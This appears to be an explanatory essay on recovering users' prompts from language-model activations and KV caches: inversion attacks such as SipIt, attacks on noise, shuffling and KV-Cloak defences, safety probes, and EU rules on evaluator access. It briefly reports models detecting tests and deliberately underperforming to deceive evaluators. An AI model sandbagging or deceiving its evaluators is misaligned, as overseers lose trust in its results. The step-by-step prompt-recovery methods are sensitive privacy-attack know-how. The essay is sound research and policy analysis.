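The prompts collide exactly where h is zero. The model consists of multiplications, additions, exponentials, divisions by non-zero numbers and smooth activation functions. All of these are real-analytic, which means a power series gives their exact value near any point. Combinations of real-analytic functions are also real-analytic, so h is too.

A real-analytic function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set with no volume (a set of "measure zero"). Suppose a toy model has two weights, x and y, and gives one prompt the value x² and another the value y. The prompts get the same value only on the curve y = x², and a random point in the plane has zero probability of landing exactly on that curve. The guarantee fails for functions like ReLU, an activation function that leaves positive inputs unchanged but outputs zero for negative ones, which make up half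 the number line.

To show that h is not zero everywhere, the researchers need only one setting of the weights that separates the two prompts. If the prompts end in different tokens, they set all the attention and MLP weights to zero and give the two tokens different embeddings. Each layer then adds nothing, so the last vector is the last token's embedding. If the prompts differ only in length, they set the same weights to zero and give the two final positions different position embeddings, the vectors that some models add to mark each token's place. If the prompts differ only earlier on, such as "cats chase mice" and "dogs chase mice", they set one attention head so that the last token attends almost entirely to the first differing word and copies information about it.

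No trained model looks like this, but the example only has to show that h isn't zero everywhere. There are finitely many pairs of prompts, and the probability that at least one of finitely many zero-probability events happens is still zero.

Training could undo this if it moved many different starting weights onto the exceptional set. One step of gradient descent replaces θ with θ − η∇L(θ), where L is the loss and η is the step size. With a single weight and L = θ²/2, the new weight is (1 − η)θ. A step size of 1 sends every starting value to zero, but a step size of 0.5 halves each one, so different starting values stay different.

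For a whole model, the Jacobian determinant measures how much a training step stretches or shrinks volume around each point in the space of weights. This determinant is also real-analytic, and the researchers find a point where it isn't zero, so it is non-zero almost everywhere. Therefore, no finite number of training steps can flatten a spread-out distribution of weights onto a set with no volume.

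### What the theorem assumes

The theorem requires smooth activation functions, starting weights drawn from a continuous distribution, and gradient descent with step sizes between 0 and 1. Somebody could still deliberately make two different prompts produce the same activations, for instance by giving two tokens the same embedding.

The proof also relies on learned position embeddings, like GPT-2's, to distinguish prompts of different lengths. Llama and many other recent models instead rotate the queries and keys in the attention step. In these models, if nothing precedes the text, a prompt containing the same token twice has exactly the same last vector as the token alone, whatever the weights. Both tokens start with the same vector, so attention averages identical values and returns that value at each position, and the same happens in every later layer. Llama avoids this problem by starting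 every text with a special marker, which adds a different value to the average.

*Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* (von Strauss, 2025) proves a version that allows for such cases. For each layer, either the model has collisions whatever its weights, or the set of weights that cause collisions has measure zero. The result also covers other smooth training methods, such as Adam, but not gradient clipping or low-precision updates, which are both common in training large models.

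### What rounding changes

Computers store weights and activations as rounded numbers, and the probability argument doesn't apply to those. A 16-bit weight has at most 65,536 possible values, so a model's weights have only finitely many possible settings. A finite set of settings has measure zero, so a guarantee that holds outside some set of measure zero might not hold for any of them.

For very long prompts, rounding makes collisions unavoidable. A vector of 4,096 two-byte numbers has fewer possible values than there are prompts of 3,900 tokens, so some prompts of that length must share a vector. Llama-3.1-8B accepts prompts of up to 128,000 tokens. But almost all possible prompts this long are gibberish, so the argument doesn't show that any two sensible texts collide. It also applies only to the vector at the last position. Someone who has the vectors at every position gets a new vector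 for each token.

The theorem also doesn't guarantee a minimum distance between vectors. Two vectors that differ only in the thirtieth decimal place are distinct in theory, but a computer will usually store them as identical. Experiments are therefore needed to measure how far apart the vectors are in practice.

### The search for collisions

Nikolaou and colleagues sampled 100,000 prompts from Wikipedia, two large text collections and Python code, and compared the last-token vectors of every pair, about five billion in total. They found no collisions, which they defined as distances below 10⁻⁶. The table gives the smallest distance for four of the models.

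| Model | First layer | Middle layer | Last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.001 | 0.129 | 0.620 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.002 | 0.187 | 1.274 |
| Phi-4-mini | 0.014 | 1.336 | 9.020 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, with 4-bit weights | 0.005 | 0.465 | 3.975 |

The distances are larger in later layers because the vectors get longer, so the increase doesn't mean that prompts become easier to tell apart. When von Strauss divided the distances by the vectors' average length, the results stayed roughly stable from layer to layer.

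The researchers then took the ten prompts with the closest vectors, added every token in the vocabulary to each, and compared the resulting vectors. The paper reports more than 343 billion pairs for each of two models, again with no collisions. That figure fits only Gemma 3-1B, whose vocabulary allows about 34 billion pairs per prompt. GPT-2's smaller vocabulary allows about 1.3 billion per prompt, or 13 billion in total. This test is more relevant to recovering prompts than the earlier one, because it checks whether different next tokens can be told apart when they follow the same prompt.

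Rounding the weights to four or eight bits produced no collisions either. That is a mild test, since a model with rounded weights can still compute its activations with more precision. Von Strauss rounded the activations themselves, using up to 100,000 film reviews and web texts. There were no collisions at 16 or 8 bits, but at 4 bits, 1,713 pairs, a tiny share of the total, collided in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, mostly in the later layers. The rounding was also crude. The largest entry in each layer set the spacing of the 16 levels, so a few extreme values could make the levels too coarse for the other entries.

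Von Strauss also reports that longer prompts bring a model closer to collisions, because the vector moves less for each token that differs. This is weak evidence because two unrelated long texts differ at almost every position. Dividing the distance between their vectors by the number of differing tokens therefore gives a smaller result for longer texts, even if the vectors are just as far apart.

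### How SipIt recovers a prompt

SipIt needs the vectors at every position of one layer and the ability to run the model. The vector at each position depends only on the token there and the tokens before it, so SipIt can recover the tokens one at a time.

Suppose the vocabulary is a, b and c, each vector has two numbers, and the attacker holds (0.9, 0.1) for the first position and (0.4, 0.7) for the second. The attacker runs each token through the model by itself:

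- a gives (0.9, 0.1), which matches.
- b gives (0.2, 0.8).
- c gives (0.5, 0.5).

The first token is therefore a. The attacker now tries each possible second token after it:

- a a gives (0.8, 0.3) at the second position.
- a b gives (0.4, 0.7), which matches.
- a c gives (0.6, 0.6).

The prompt is "a b". Finding it took at most six checks, and there are nine possible two-token prompts. For a prompt of T tokens and a vocabulary of V tokens, SipIt needs at most T × V checks, while a blind search has to consider V^T prompts. GPT-2's vocabulary has 50,257 tokens, so SipIt needs at most about a million checks to recover a 20-token prompt, out of about 10⁹⁴ possible prompts.

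Checking each candidate token requires running part of the model, so the order of the candidates affects how long the search takes. SipIt uses gradients to adjust an input vector towards one that would produce the observed activations. It then tries the token whose embedding is nearest to that vector, and if the token fails, rules it out and continues the search. The table gives the results of Nikolaou and colleagues on a single A100 graphics processor.

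| Model and method | Prompts | Tokens in each | Tokens recovered | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small, SipIt | 100 | 20 | 100% | 28 seconds |
| GPT-2 Small, candidates in random order | 100 | 20 | 100% | 65 minutes |
| Mistral-7B with 4-bit weights, SipIt | 50 | 10 | 100% | 112 seconds |
| Llama-3.1-8B with 4-bit weights, SipIt | 50 | 10 | 100% | 549 seconds |

One in ten of the GPT-2 prompts was a random string of tokens, so the method doesn't depend on the text making sense. In the two larger models, SipIt tried an average of about 0.2% of the vocabulary at each position, or roughly 270 tokens for Llama. In a separate test with prompts of 20 to 200 tokens, recovering a prompt from the last layer's activations took only slightly longer than from the first layer's.

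These prompts are much shorter than many real ones. At Llama's rate of 55 seconds per token, recovering the 4,112-token medical question from the Shanghai experiments would take about two and a half days, and probably longer because each check has to process more text. A motivated attacker could still easily do this.

Thomas and colleagues had already recovered prompts by matching one token at a time, and their method was faster than SipIt. SipIt mainly adds a guarantee that only one token can match at each position if the theorem's assumptions hold and the activations are exact.

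### How much error SipIt tolerates

An attacker's copy of the activations may be slightly wrong, because of rounding or because someone has added noise. Let Δ be the smallest distance between the vectors of any two candidate tokens after the same beginning. SipIt still recovers the right token if the error e satisfies

‖e‖ < Δ/2

If an observed vector is less than Δ/2 from the correct candidate, it is more than Δ/2 from all the others. In the three-token example, the closest candidates at the second position are (0.4, 0.7) and (0.6, 0.6), which are about 0.22 apart, so the right token is still the closest match for any error smaller than 0.11.

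The condition has to hold at each position separately. Once the attacker has the right token, they can recompute its effect on later positions exactly, so small errors don't build up. But a wrong token makes the calculation wrong at every later position.

Von Strauss proved the same half-the-gap rule for whole prompts and applied it to rounding. If the rounding levels are δ apart, each entry moves by at most δ/2, and a vector of 4,096 entries moves by at most √4,096 × δ/2 = 32δ. Rounding therefore can't cause a collision if δ is less than 1/64 of the smallest gap.

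These limits are for the worst case, in which the error points straight at another candidate. Random noise spread over 4,096 entries has only about 1/64 of its length along any one direction, so an attacker who picks the nearest candidate can usually still find the right one when random errors are much larger than Δ/2.

### A second test of SipIt

In July 2026, Słowikowski and Majewski compared SipIt with their own gradient-based method. Like the Shanghai attacks, their method first finds a matching input vector and only then looks for real tokens. It runs the closest candidates through the model one at a time and keeps the first one that fits.

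With 1,000 adjustment steps and up to 2,000 candidates per position, the algorithm recovered 66.9% of ten-token prompts exactly from GPT-2's last layer. With 2,000 steps and 10,000 candidates, a fifth of the vocabulary, it recovered 97.5%. Słowikowski and Majewski attribute the improvement to the longer list of candidates, but the extra steps also helped, since 2,000 steps with 2,000 candidates gave 84% in another of their tests.

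Another group tested SipIt and their own method on the same 100 prompts. SipIt recovered every prompt at 0.65 seconds per token, while the more accurate version of the group's method recovered 96% at 30.6 seconds per token. This independently confirms SipIt's accuracy, but only for ten-token prompts and a small model from 2019.

### Identifying a prompt and recovering it

The paper's title moves from "injective" to "invertible", but the two need different things, and an attack on a closed model needs more still.

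| Claim | What it requires | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The last vector identifies the prompt | Exact arithmetic and the theorem's other assumptions | The proof, and no collisions in billions of pairs |
| Someone can recover the exact prompt efficiently | The vectors at every position, and the model's weights | SipIt, mostly on prompts of 10 to 20 tokens |
| Someone can recover users' prompts from a closed model | The vectors at every position, and a substitute for the weights | Approximate reconstructions in the Shanghai experiments |

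Nikolaou and colleagues leave to future work the problem of recovering a prompt efficiently from only the last token's vector. Their conclusion that stored activations should carry the same data-protection duties as the prompts is therefore best supported when someone stores the vectors for every token.

Zhao, He and colleagues (2025), in *Rep2Text*, trained a second model to decode the last vector, using 640,000 Wikipedia passages of 16 tokens each. From that single vector, the decoder recovered about half the words on average, counting words even if they were in the wrong order. The score at each model's best layer was 0.48 for Llama-3.1-8B (layer 10) and 0.64 for Gemma-7B (layer 26). The decoder usually recovered the topic even when it got the wording wrong.

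Recovery gets much worse as the text gets longer. In *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language*, Badger (2026) trained decoders on last-layer vectors from two small models and counted a token as correct only if it was in the right position.

| Length of text | Llama, 1 billion parameters | Qwen3, 0.6 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| 16 tokens | 34.8% | 35.7% |
| 64 tokens | 11.2% | 12.7% |
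| 256 tokens | 6.0% | 6.6% |
| 512 tokens | 5.3% | 5.6% |

A decoder for a small model with random, untrained weights got 4.7% at 512 tokens, so the last two figures are hardly better than nothing. Badger accepts that nearly any model gives different outputs for a finite set of different texts, but argues that this is little evidence that anyone can find the inverse with a reasonable amount of computing. The limit in these tests was about 24 hours on one H100 graphics processor.

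The vector is large enough to hold the text. A network that Badger trained specifically to store text recovered 95% of the tokens in 256-token passages from a single vector of 512 numbers. Predicting the next word usually depends on only a few of the earlier ones, so ordinary training does little to make a model keep the rest in an easily readable form. A larger decoder with more training might still recover more of the text.

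Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026) showed in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* that, in theory, enough of a model's answers also determine its system prompt, the hidden instructions that precede a conversation, but recovering the prompt was harder in practice. They told a model to love a particular animal, had it continue sequences of numbers, and tried to work out the instructions from 10,000 of its answers. Seven of eight existing search methods never named the animal in 20 runs each. The researchers' own method named it in 18 of 20 runs, but produced paraphrases of the instructions rather than the exact wording.

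If the activations determine the whole prompt, they also determine anything the user said in it about politics. So if a classifier failed in the political audit that Casper and colleagues imagined, that would show only that this classifier couldn't find the information.

An auditor of a closed model may not need the weights to use SipIt's method. If the provider returns activations for any text the auditor submits, the auditor can check each candidate token by sending it as a query. Trying candidates in random order would take an average of about 64,000 queries per token with Llama-3's vocabulary, which a provider would probably notice. A language model that ranks likely next tokens could greatly reduce that number for ordinary prose. A provider could make this harder by limiting queries or by returning only a probe's score instead of the activations.

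## Adding noise or scrambling activations before sharing them

One way to protect users is to alter activations before sharing them, but the recipient needs the information they contain. In collaborative inference, the next party computes the rest of the model from these vectors, and much of what the later layers use is the user's text. According to Dong and colleagues, this is the basic reason noise works badly, since noise that hides the words also tends to hide what the model needs to answer.

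An auditor can be given an altered copy of the activations while the model keeps using the clean ones, so the alteration can harm the audit but not the user's answer. Most of the experiments, however, concern collaborative inference or the KV cache, and their measure of a defence is how well the model still answers questions.

### Four defences on Llama-3-8B

Dong and colleagues protected activations from layer 16 of Llama-3-8B, using mental health questions as the private text. They attacked with the translator, which doesn't need the model's weights. They measured the damage to the model with MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on many subjects, on which guessing scores about 25%.

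Quantization stores the model's weights with fewer bits, which slightly changes the activations. Dropout sets a random share p of each vector's entries to zero and multiplies the rest by 1/(1 − p). The third defence adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to the token embeddings, and the fourth adds noise to the activations themselves, following a method from differential privacy. In the table, similarity measures how close the rebuilt text is in meaning to the original, on a scale up to 100.

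| Defence | MMLU | Reconstruction |
|---|---|---|
| None | 65% | Similarity 97.3, token F1 88.8 |
| 8-bit weights | 65% | Similarity 97.4, token F1 88.8 |
| 4-bit weights | 62% | Similarity 97.2, token F1 88.6 |
| Dropout, p of 0.7 or more | Near 25% | Similarity above 70 |
| Embedding noise, σ up to 0.005 | Almost unchanged | Almost unchanged |
| Embedding noise, σ = 0.01 | Below 40% | Almost unchanged |
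| Embedding noise, σ = 0.05 or 0.1 | Near 25% | Attack fails |
| Differential privacy, ε = 5,000 | Slightly lower | Almost unchanged |

Heavy dropout probably does hide many of the words, despite the similarity score. Elsewhere in the same study, reconstructions with a similarity of around 70 had a token F1 of only about 30 to 43. But at that level of dropout, the model does no better than guessing.

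Token basis selection, the attack that uses the weights, was much more sensitive to noise and recovered nothing meaningful at any of the differential privacy settings. This doesn't make noise a good defence against someone who has the weights, because the token-by-token matching of Thomas and colleagues works far better on noisy activations.

### What an epsilon of 5,000 promises

Differential privacy is a mathematical limit on how much an output can reveal about an input. A randomised procedure M is ε-differentially private if, for any two inputs x and x′ that it is meant to make hard to tell apart, and any set S of possible outputs,

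P(M(x) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε · P(M(x′) ∈ S)

With ε = 0.1, any output is at most about 1.1 times as likely under one input as under the other, so seeing the output reveals very little about which input produced it.

To apply this, Dong and colleagues first clipped the activations to between −200 and 200, a range wide enough for the largest values they had seen. One entry can then differ by at most 400 between two prompts. The standard method adds noise from a Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak and heavier tails than a bell curve, with scale

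b = range / ε = 400 / 5,000 = 0.08

The paper prints this fraction upside down, which would add more noise when the privacy guarantee is weaker. A scale of 0.08 gives a standard deviation of about 0.11.

As described, the guarantee covers only one entry of one vector. Changing the prompt can change all 4,096 entries, so ε for the whole vector is 4,096 × 5,000, or about 20 million. For the vectors of a 100-token prompt, ε is about two billion.

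Even for one entry, the guarantee provides almost no protection, because it allows an output to be e^5,000 (about 10^2,171) times as likely under one prompt as under another. Lowering ε to 1 for one entry would require noise with a scale of 400, twice the largest value that clipping allows.

The formula describes the worst case, so a weak guarantee doesn't prove that the text leaks. But the noise is also too small to hide the text. Suppose the vectors for two prompts differ by 0.1 in every entry. The value of one noisy entry is typically only about 1.7 times as likely under the right prompt as under the wrong one. Over 4,096 entries, these factors multiply to about 10^950, so an attacker choosing between the two prompts would practically never be wrong.

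### Shuffling the numbers

Other schemes keep the values exact but change their order. *PermLLM* (2024) uses cryptography to divide inference between the user and the provider. Cryptography is slow for some steps, such as normalisation, so PermLLM reveals shuffled numbers for those steps. For normalisation, it shuffles the entries within each token's vector and then the order of the tokens. Two related schemes, STIP and Centaur, shuffle the entries of each vector and rearrange the model's weights to match.

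Shuffling a vector's 4,096 entries makes their original order infeasible to guess, because there are more than 2^43,250 possible arrangements. *Hidden No More* (Thomas, Zahran and colleagues, 2025) showed that an attacker with the model's weights doesn't need to guess the order, because shuffling leaves the set of values unchanged. If a candidate token gives the vector (3, −1, 2) and the attacker holds (2, 3, −1), sorting both gives (−1, 2, 3), so they match.

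Shuffling the token vectors doesn't help much either, because the attacker can recover the tokens in their original order. Only one vector depends on the first token alone, so the attacker compares every candidate for the first token with all the vectors and removes the one that matches. The next match must depend on that token and one more, so the attacker finds the second token the same way, then repeats this for the rest of the text.

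With both kinds of shuffling, Thomas and colleagues still recovered at least 99.0% of prompts perfectly from Gemma-2-2B and at least 97.6% from Llama-3.1-8B at every layer they tested.

STIP and Centaur hide the table of token embeddings from the server to prevent such attacks. But many models use the same table to produce their output, so the server still has a shuffled copy. With other models, the server could collect embeddings from users' requests.

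The case against *PermLLM* is weaker. It guards against a search through possible inputs by giving the shuffled values to the user, who already knows the prompt. The attack matters for *PermLLM* only if someone else takes over the user's part of the computation.

Thomas and colleagues also combined shuffling with other changes to Gemma-2-2B. The table gives the ROUGE-L score at the most vulnerable layer. ROUGE-L measures how much of the text the attack recovered in the right order, from 0 to 1. LiveBench tests reasoning, mathematics and language, and its scores are relative to the unaltered model.

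| Change | Recovered without shuffling | Recovered with both kinds | LiveBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 1.00 | 100% |
| Embedding noise, σ = 0.01 | 0.93 | 0.07 | 101.4% |
| Embedding noise, σ = 0.1 | 0.91 | 0.01 | 5.8% |
| Random vector before the prompt | 0.93 | 0.19 | 102.9% |
| 8-bit weights | 0.89 | 0.73 | 97.6% |
| 4-bit weights | 0.88 | 0.71 | 92.2% |

Noise alone barely protected the text, even at levels that ruined the model's performance, but a small amount (σ = 0.01) combined with shuffling stopped the attack without measurably hurting performance. The same amount badly damaged Llama-3-8B in the Shanghai tests, presumably because the two models' embeddings differ in size. Thomas and colleagues warn that an improved attack might still succeed. Their attack removes a vector from the pool after each match, so one early mistake can make all the later matches wrong. The low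 scores may therefore be due more to this weakness than to any lack of information in the vectors.

### Splitting the prompt between machines

*Hidden No More* instead proposes giving each machine only some of the tokens' vectors. *Cascade*, by Thomas, Zahran and colleagues, explains how this works. Most steps in a layer treat each token separately, so a machine can do them for its own share of the tokens. A second group of machines computes attention between pairs of shares, and the first group combines the partial results into exactly what the undivided model would produce.

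Suppose one machine holds the vectors for tokens 1, 2, 7 and 8. It can identify the first two tokens easily. But the vector for token 7 depends on every token before it, so the machine has to guess tokens 3 to 7 together. Gemma's vocabulary has 256,000 tokens, so there are up to 10²⁷ combinations.

An attacker can also train a model to fill in the missing tokens. Such a model reached a ROUGE-L score of 0.70 when four machines took single tokens in turn, but only 0.22 when runs of eight tokens were shared among eight machines. In the speed test, that larger setup used 18 machines and took 0.74 seconds to process 128 tokens with BERT-Base, a small language model. Ordinary inference took 0.09 seconds, and two cryptographic methods took 34 and 55 seconds.

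Thomas and colleagues do not claim that their method is provably secure. It requires that the machines not pool their shares, and at the first layer each machine can effectively read its own tokens. A run of eight tokens can contain a name and a diagnosis, so both could leak even when the average score for the whole prompt is low.

### Scrambling the KV cache

Cached keys and values need protection for longer than ordinary activations, because serving systems keep them, move them between machines and sometimes store them outside protected memory. *Shadow in the Cache* (Luo, Shao and colleagues, 2025) tested three ways of reading prompts from cached keys and values, using 1,000 real chatbot conversations.

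Token-by-token matching was again the most effective attack. In five models, an attacker who had the model's weights and had first studied how its cache behaves on known text recovered almost everything from any single layer tested. Another test targeted a fine-tuned 8B model using only the weights of its public base model. On a similarity scale where 1 is a perfect match and unrelated text scores below 0.1, the attack scored 0.89 at the first layer, 0.26 at a middle layer and 0.76 at the last.

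A cruder attack loads the stolen cache into the model and adds the instruction "Repeat the previous content". It averaged 0.58, so a defence also has to make the cache unreadable to the model.

Luo and colleagues' defence, KV-Cloak, scrambles the cache in blocks, typically of 16 tokens. If K holds a block's keys, with one row per token, the system stores

K′ = S P (K + A) M

M mixes the numbers within each row. A adds large marker values, P shuffles the rows, and S mixes the rows together. The system draws a new P for every block but reuses the other three matrices. It can read the markers to undo the scrambling, so it doesn't need to store P. It can also build M into the model's weights in advance. Attention depends on products of queries and keys, and multiplying the queries by the matching inverse leaves those products unchanged:

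(q(M⁻¹)ᵀ)(kM)ᵀ = qkᵀ

KV-Cloak kept all three attacks from recovering anything better than random text and left accuracy almost unchanged. Llama-3.1-8B scored 66.8% on MMLU with and without it. Noise calibrated for differential privacy did far worse. Even with ε at 100 million, it cut Llama-3.2-1B's MMLU score from 33.5% to 26.2%, close to guessing, and the strongest attack still recovered nearly all the text.

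The defence added about 15 milliseconds per gigabyte of cache, compared with about 3,000 for AES, a standard encryption method. But Luo and colleagues measured both with unoptimised code, so the test doesn't show that encryption has to be that slow.

The security argument again depends on the number of possible shuffles. Luo and colleagues estimate that finding the secret matrices takes on the order of (b²d + bd²) · b! operations, for blocks of b tokens and vectors of d numbers. For b = 16 and d = 128, this is about 6 × 10¹⁸ operations, which is large but not impossible. The computation would be infeasible with blocks of 64 tokens.

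### A prompt that makes shuffling useless

*When Shuffling Fails* (Yi, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) showed that an attacker can avoid that computation by sending the same token repeatedly. In the first layer, a token's value vector depends only on the token itself, so all rows of the block are identical and shuffling them changes nothing.

Luo and colleagues added the markers partly because they foresaw the problem of repeated tokens, but the default code puts a marker in only one row. A block of 16 identical tokens therefore has only 16 distinguishable scrambled versions, one for each position of the marker, instead of 16! (about 2 × 10¹³).

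The attacker collects these versions and subtracts one from another. The repeated token cancels out, leaving

Cᵢ − Cⱼ = (sᵢ − sⱼ)aᵀ

where a is the marker and sᵢ and sⱼ are columns of the secret matrix S. From such differences the attacker can work out the marker and S, and then use the known token to find M. Because KV-Cloak reuses these secrets, the attacker can now unscramble other users' blocks and look up each row in a table made from the public model.

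Yi and colleagues recovered every token in each block for 3,000 real prompts, but not the order within the block. They then used a language model to order the tokens, and on a sample of 602 prompts the results had an average similarity of 0.947 to the originals. Even without the order, the tokens can expose a secret. In 100 invented cases, each with a list of 100 possible passwords, card numbers or similar values, they identified the right one 97.5% of the time.

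The attacker has to read the scrambled cache and get their own prompts processed with the same secrets as the victim's. A cloud operator with access to the cache might be able to do both, but Yi and colleagues didn't measure how often real services reuse secrets across users. Changing the row secrets between requests stops the attacker from reusing what they have learned. KV-Cloak's developers have confirmed the vulnerability. Yi and colleagues propose replacing the scrambling with authenticated encryption, which also detects tampering.

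### Inferring facts without rebuilding the text

A defence can prevent reconstruction and still expose a sensitive fact. In *Privacy Risks of Intermediate Representations*, Lyu, Cao and colleagues (2026) matched activations against a list of candidate attributes, without labelled training examples. They used a sliding window of activations because an attribute may span several tokens. Across three language models, the top-ranked candidate was correct up to 99.7%, 98.0% and 98.6% of the time on three real-world datasets. The attacker needs a list that contains the right answer, but such a list is easy to write for attributes like nationality or age group.

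That attack still reads the activations of the user's text. *Privacy Leakage from Recurrent State in LLM Inference* (Fu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) examines a much smaller disclosure, a few noisy numbers from a model's recurrent state. Some recent models replace part of the KV cache with this state, which has a fixed size and is updated with every token. The few numbers were enough to predict the service's hidden response rules, private facts from the conversation, and personal attributes of people who weren't in the training data. The private facts remained detectable after the conversation moved on to public topics.

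Fu and colleagues inferred users' ages from the power consumption of a shared graphics processor, without access to any activations. The attacker needed repeated requests and prior calibration, and the texts came from a synthetic collection, so the experiment differed greatly from an attack on a working service.

### Would a safety probe still work?

In their defence tests, Dong, Thomas and Luo and their colleagues measured whether the model could still answer, but not whether a probe could still detect lies or harmful requests. Khatri (2026) comes closer to testing this in *Same Probe, Different Numbers*. Khatri trained 768 probes for sentiment and spam, then changed the numerical precision and the number of prompts processed together. The resulting changes to the activations came from rounding, not from a privacy defence.

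On prompts, the probes' accuracy changed by at most 0.47 percentage points, and only 0.076% of individual verdicts changed. The largest typical disturbance was about 1% of a vector's length. Both probes and an attacker who rebuilds text by matching can clearly tolerate that much.

A provider can scramble activations by multiplying every vector h by the same secret rotation M. An auditor can still train an equally accurate probe on the scrambled vectors, because a probe with weights wM gives (wM)·(hM) = w·h. But the auditor can also train a translator on them, using texts they wrote themselves. If the provider picks a new rotation for every request, neither the translator nor the probe will work.

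Noise could in principle hinder an attacker more than a probe, because a probe can average over many tokens while an attacker has to identify each one. Suppose harmful and harmless prompts differ by 2 in their average score, and the noise has a standard deviation of 5 in every direction. Averaging over 100 tokens reduces that standard deviation to 0.5, so a threshold halfway between the groups misclassifies about 2% of prompts. An attacker choosing between two candidate tokens whose vectors are 2 apart would be wrong 42% of the time, although context would lower that error rate.

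This advantage shrinks when the harmful passage is short. A probe that averages over ten tokens, like Google's rolling-window design, would be left with noise of about 1.6 and misjudge roughly a quarter of such windows. Averaging also helps anyone trying to infer a user's age or illness, if that information is spread through the text as widely as the harmful intent. Noise might therefore hide a user's exact words from an auditor while leaving such attributes readable.

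## European rules on evaluators' access and on users' data

Adding noise to activations or scrambling them doesn't yet protect users' text while keeping the activations useful to an auditor, so users depend on rules about who may receive activations and why. In the EU, the AI Act and its code of practice govern evaluators' access to advanced models, and the code mentions activations by name. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) governs what anyone may do with users' data. The code's access rules cover model testing and don't entitle evaluators to users' conversations.

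### What the Code of Practice requires

The safety and security chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) is for companies whose models are advanced enough to pose what the AI Act calls systemic risk. Companies that sign it agree to evaluate these models for dangers such as help with weapons, large cyber-attacks and loss of human control.

Under Appendix 3.4, evaluation teams must get "adequate access" to the model, "including, as appropriate, access to model activations, gradients, logits". (Logits are the raw scores a model gives each possible next token.) The access requirement also covers the model's written reasoning and the version with the fewest safeguards. Teams must also have enough time, and the appendix describes at least 20 business days as suitable for most evaluations.

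The glossary says the items that follow "including" are the minimum, but the words "as appropriate" considerably weaken that requirement. The glossary defines "appropriate" as suitable and necessary for assessing or reducing the risk, whether through best practice, the state of the art or something more innovative. A company could therefore argue that a model's answers are enough to test its knowledge of pathogens, so activations aren't necessary.

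Appendix 3.2 requires companies to minimise the risk that a model deceives its evaluators. The glossary's definition of deception covers a model that detects a test and deliberately does badly. Since models sometimes recognise tests without saying so, an evaluator's best argument is that reading only the model's answers doesn't meet this requirement.

The company makes the first decision about what access evaluators get. It must then describe the access it gave to in-house and external evaluators in its report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. The published summary of that report doesn't have to include this description, so the public may never find out whether an external evaluator saw activations.

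### In-house and external evaluators

Appendix 3.5 entitles independent external evaluators to adequate access, judged by the same standard as for in-house teams. The external evaluators must have relevant expertise and good information security, and must agree to protect trade secrets. The company must not store or analyse their test prompts or the model's answers without their permission.

A company can do without external evaluators in two cases: the new model is at least as safe, for the risk in question, as one already assessed, or the company searched early and still couldn't appoint anyone qualified. In the second case, it must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

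A separate rule, Measure 3.5, gives external evaluators free access to a model once it is on the market, but does not list activations as part of that access.

| Who evaluates | Access | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| In-house team | Activations, gradients and logits, as appropriate | The company judges what is appropriate |
| External evaluator, before release | The same standard | The two exceptions above |
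| External evaluator, after release | The strongest released version, the version with the fewest safeguards, and their written reasoning | No mention of activations |
| The Commission or its experts | Possibly everything the company's employees can access | The access must suit the evaluation's aims |

Under Measure 3.5, companies promise not to retaliate against evaluators, provided that the evaluators don't intentionally access or use confidential user data in violation of EU law. If evaluators come across such data, they may collect only what is necessary, must not pass it on, and must delete it as soon as the law allows. These conditions treat contact with users' data as an exception to be limited.

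### A proposal for three levels of access

Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) try to make "appropriate" more precise in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*. They propose three levels of access that depend mainly on how much more capable the new model is, rather than on which danger the evaluator is testing for.

| Level | Access to the model | When it might be suitable | Standard in the Code |
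|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box, with minimal information | A minor update, or a new model with low systemic risk | Best practice |
| AL2 | Grey-box, with substantial information | A significant jump in capability | State of the art |
| AL3 | White-box, with comprehensive information | A step-change in capability, or a release that depends on the evaluation | More innovative |

Grey-box access (AL2) lets an evaluator observe activations, and white-box access (AL3) also lets the evaluator change them. An evaluator could therefore run a probe with AL2 access, but would need AL3 to suppress a model's awareness of being tested, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview.

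Charnock and colleagues' match between these levels and the Code's standards is their own reading, and it doesn't bind the Commission. If they are right, AL2 should be common. According to one of the Code's recitals, appropriate measures will often require at least the state of the art. Many of the minor updates for which they suggest AL1 wouldn't need an external evaluation, because the Code exempts models that are no riskier than earlier ones.

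In practice, companies have given evaluators much less access. Charnock and colleagues found that external evaluators often get only black-box access, sometimes with the model's written reasoning, and have days instead of weeks. Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. OpenAI told METR, another evaluator, that METR's findings didn't contradict the company's internal results, but didn't show it those results. These examples date from 2025, before the Commission could enforce the rules, but Apollo was still asking companies for access to activations in 2026.

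Charnock and colleagues weigh deeper access against the risk of leaking the company's secrets and the staff time required. They suggest reducing the risk of leaks by letting evaluators work on site or through an interface that keeps the weights on the company's servers. Neither arrangement protects users if it gives evaluators activations from users' conversations.

### Legal force and enforcement

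The Code is voluntary, and following it isn't conclusive evidence of compliance with the AI Act. But the European Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have confirmed that it is an adequate way for companies to demonstrate compliance. The Commission's web page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta isn't on the list. Companies that don't sign must still obey the Act and show by other means that they do.

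The Commission has been able to enforce these obligations since 2 August 2026. It can demand information, access to a model, or measures to reduce a risk, and it can have a model withdrawn. According to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

The European Commission can demand access well beyond what the Code provides for. Under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), it can ask for the weights, access to the machines that host the model, and the ability to inspect and modify the system's state while using the model. That would include activations, although the regulation doesn't name them. The Commission can also have the company switch off logging of what the evaluators do.

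The Commission can appoint independent experts to do this work. When judging their independence, it must consider their contracts with AI companies over at least the previous 12 months. These contracts don't automatically disqualify an expert, but they could count against experienced evaluators, many of whom have worked for the companies.

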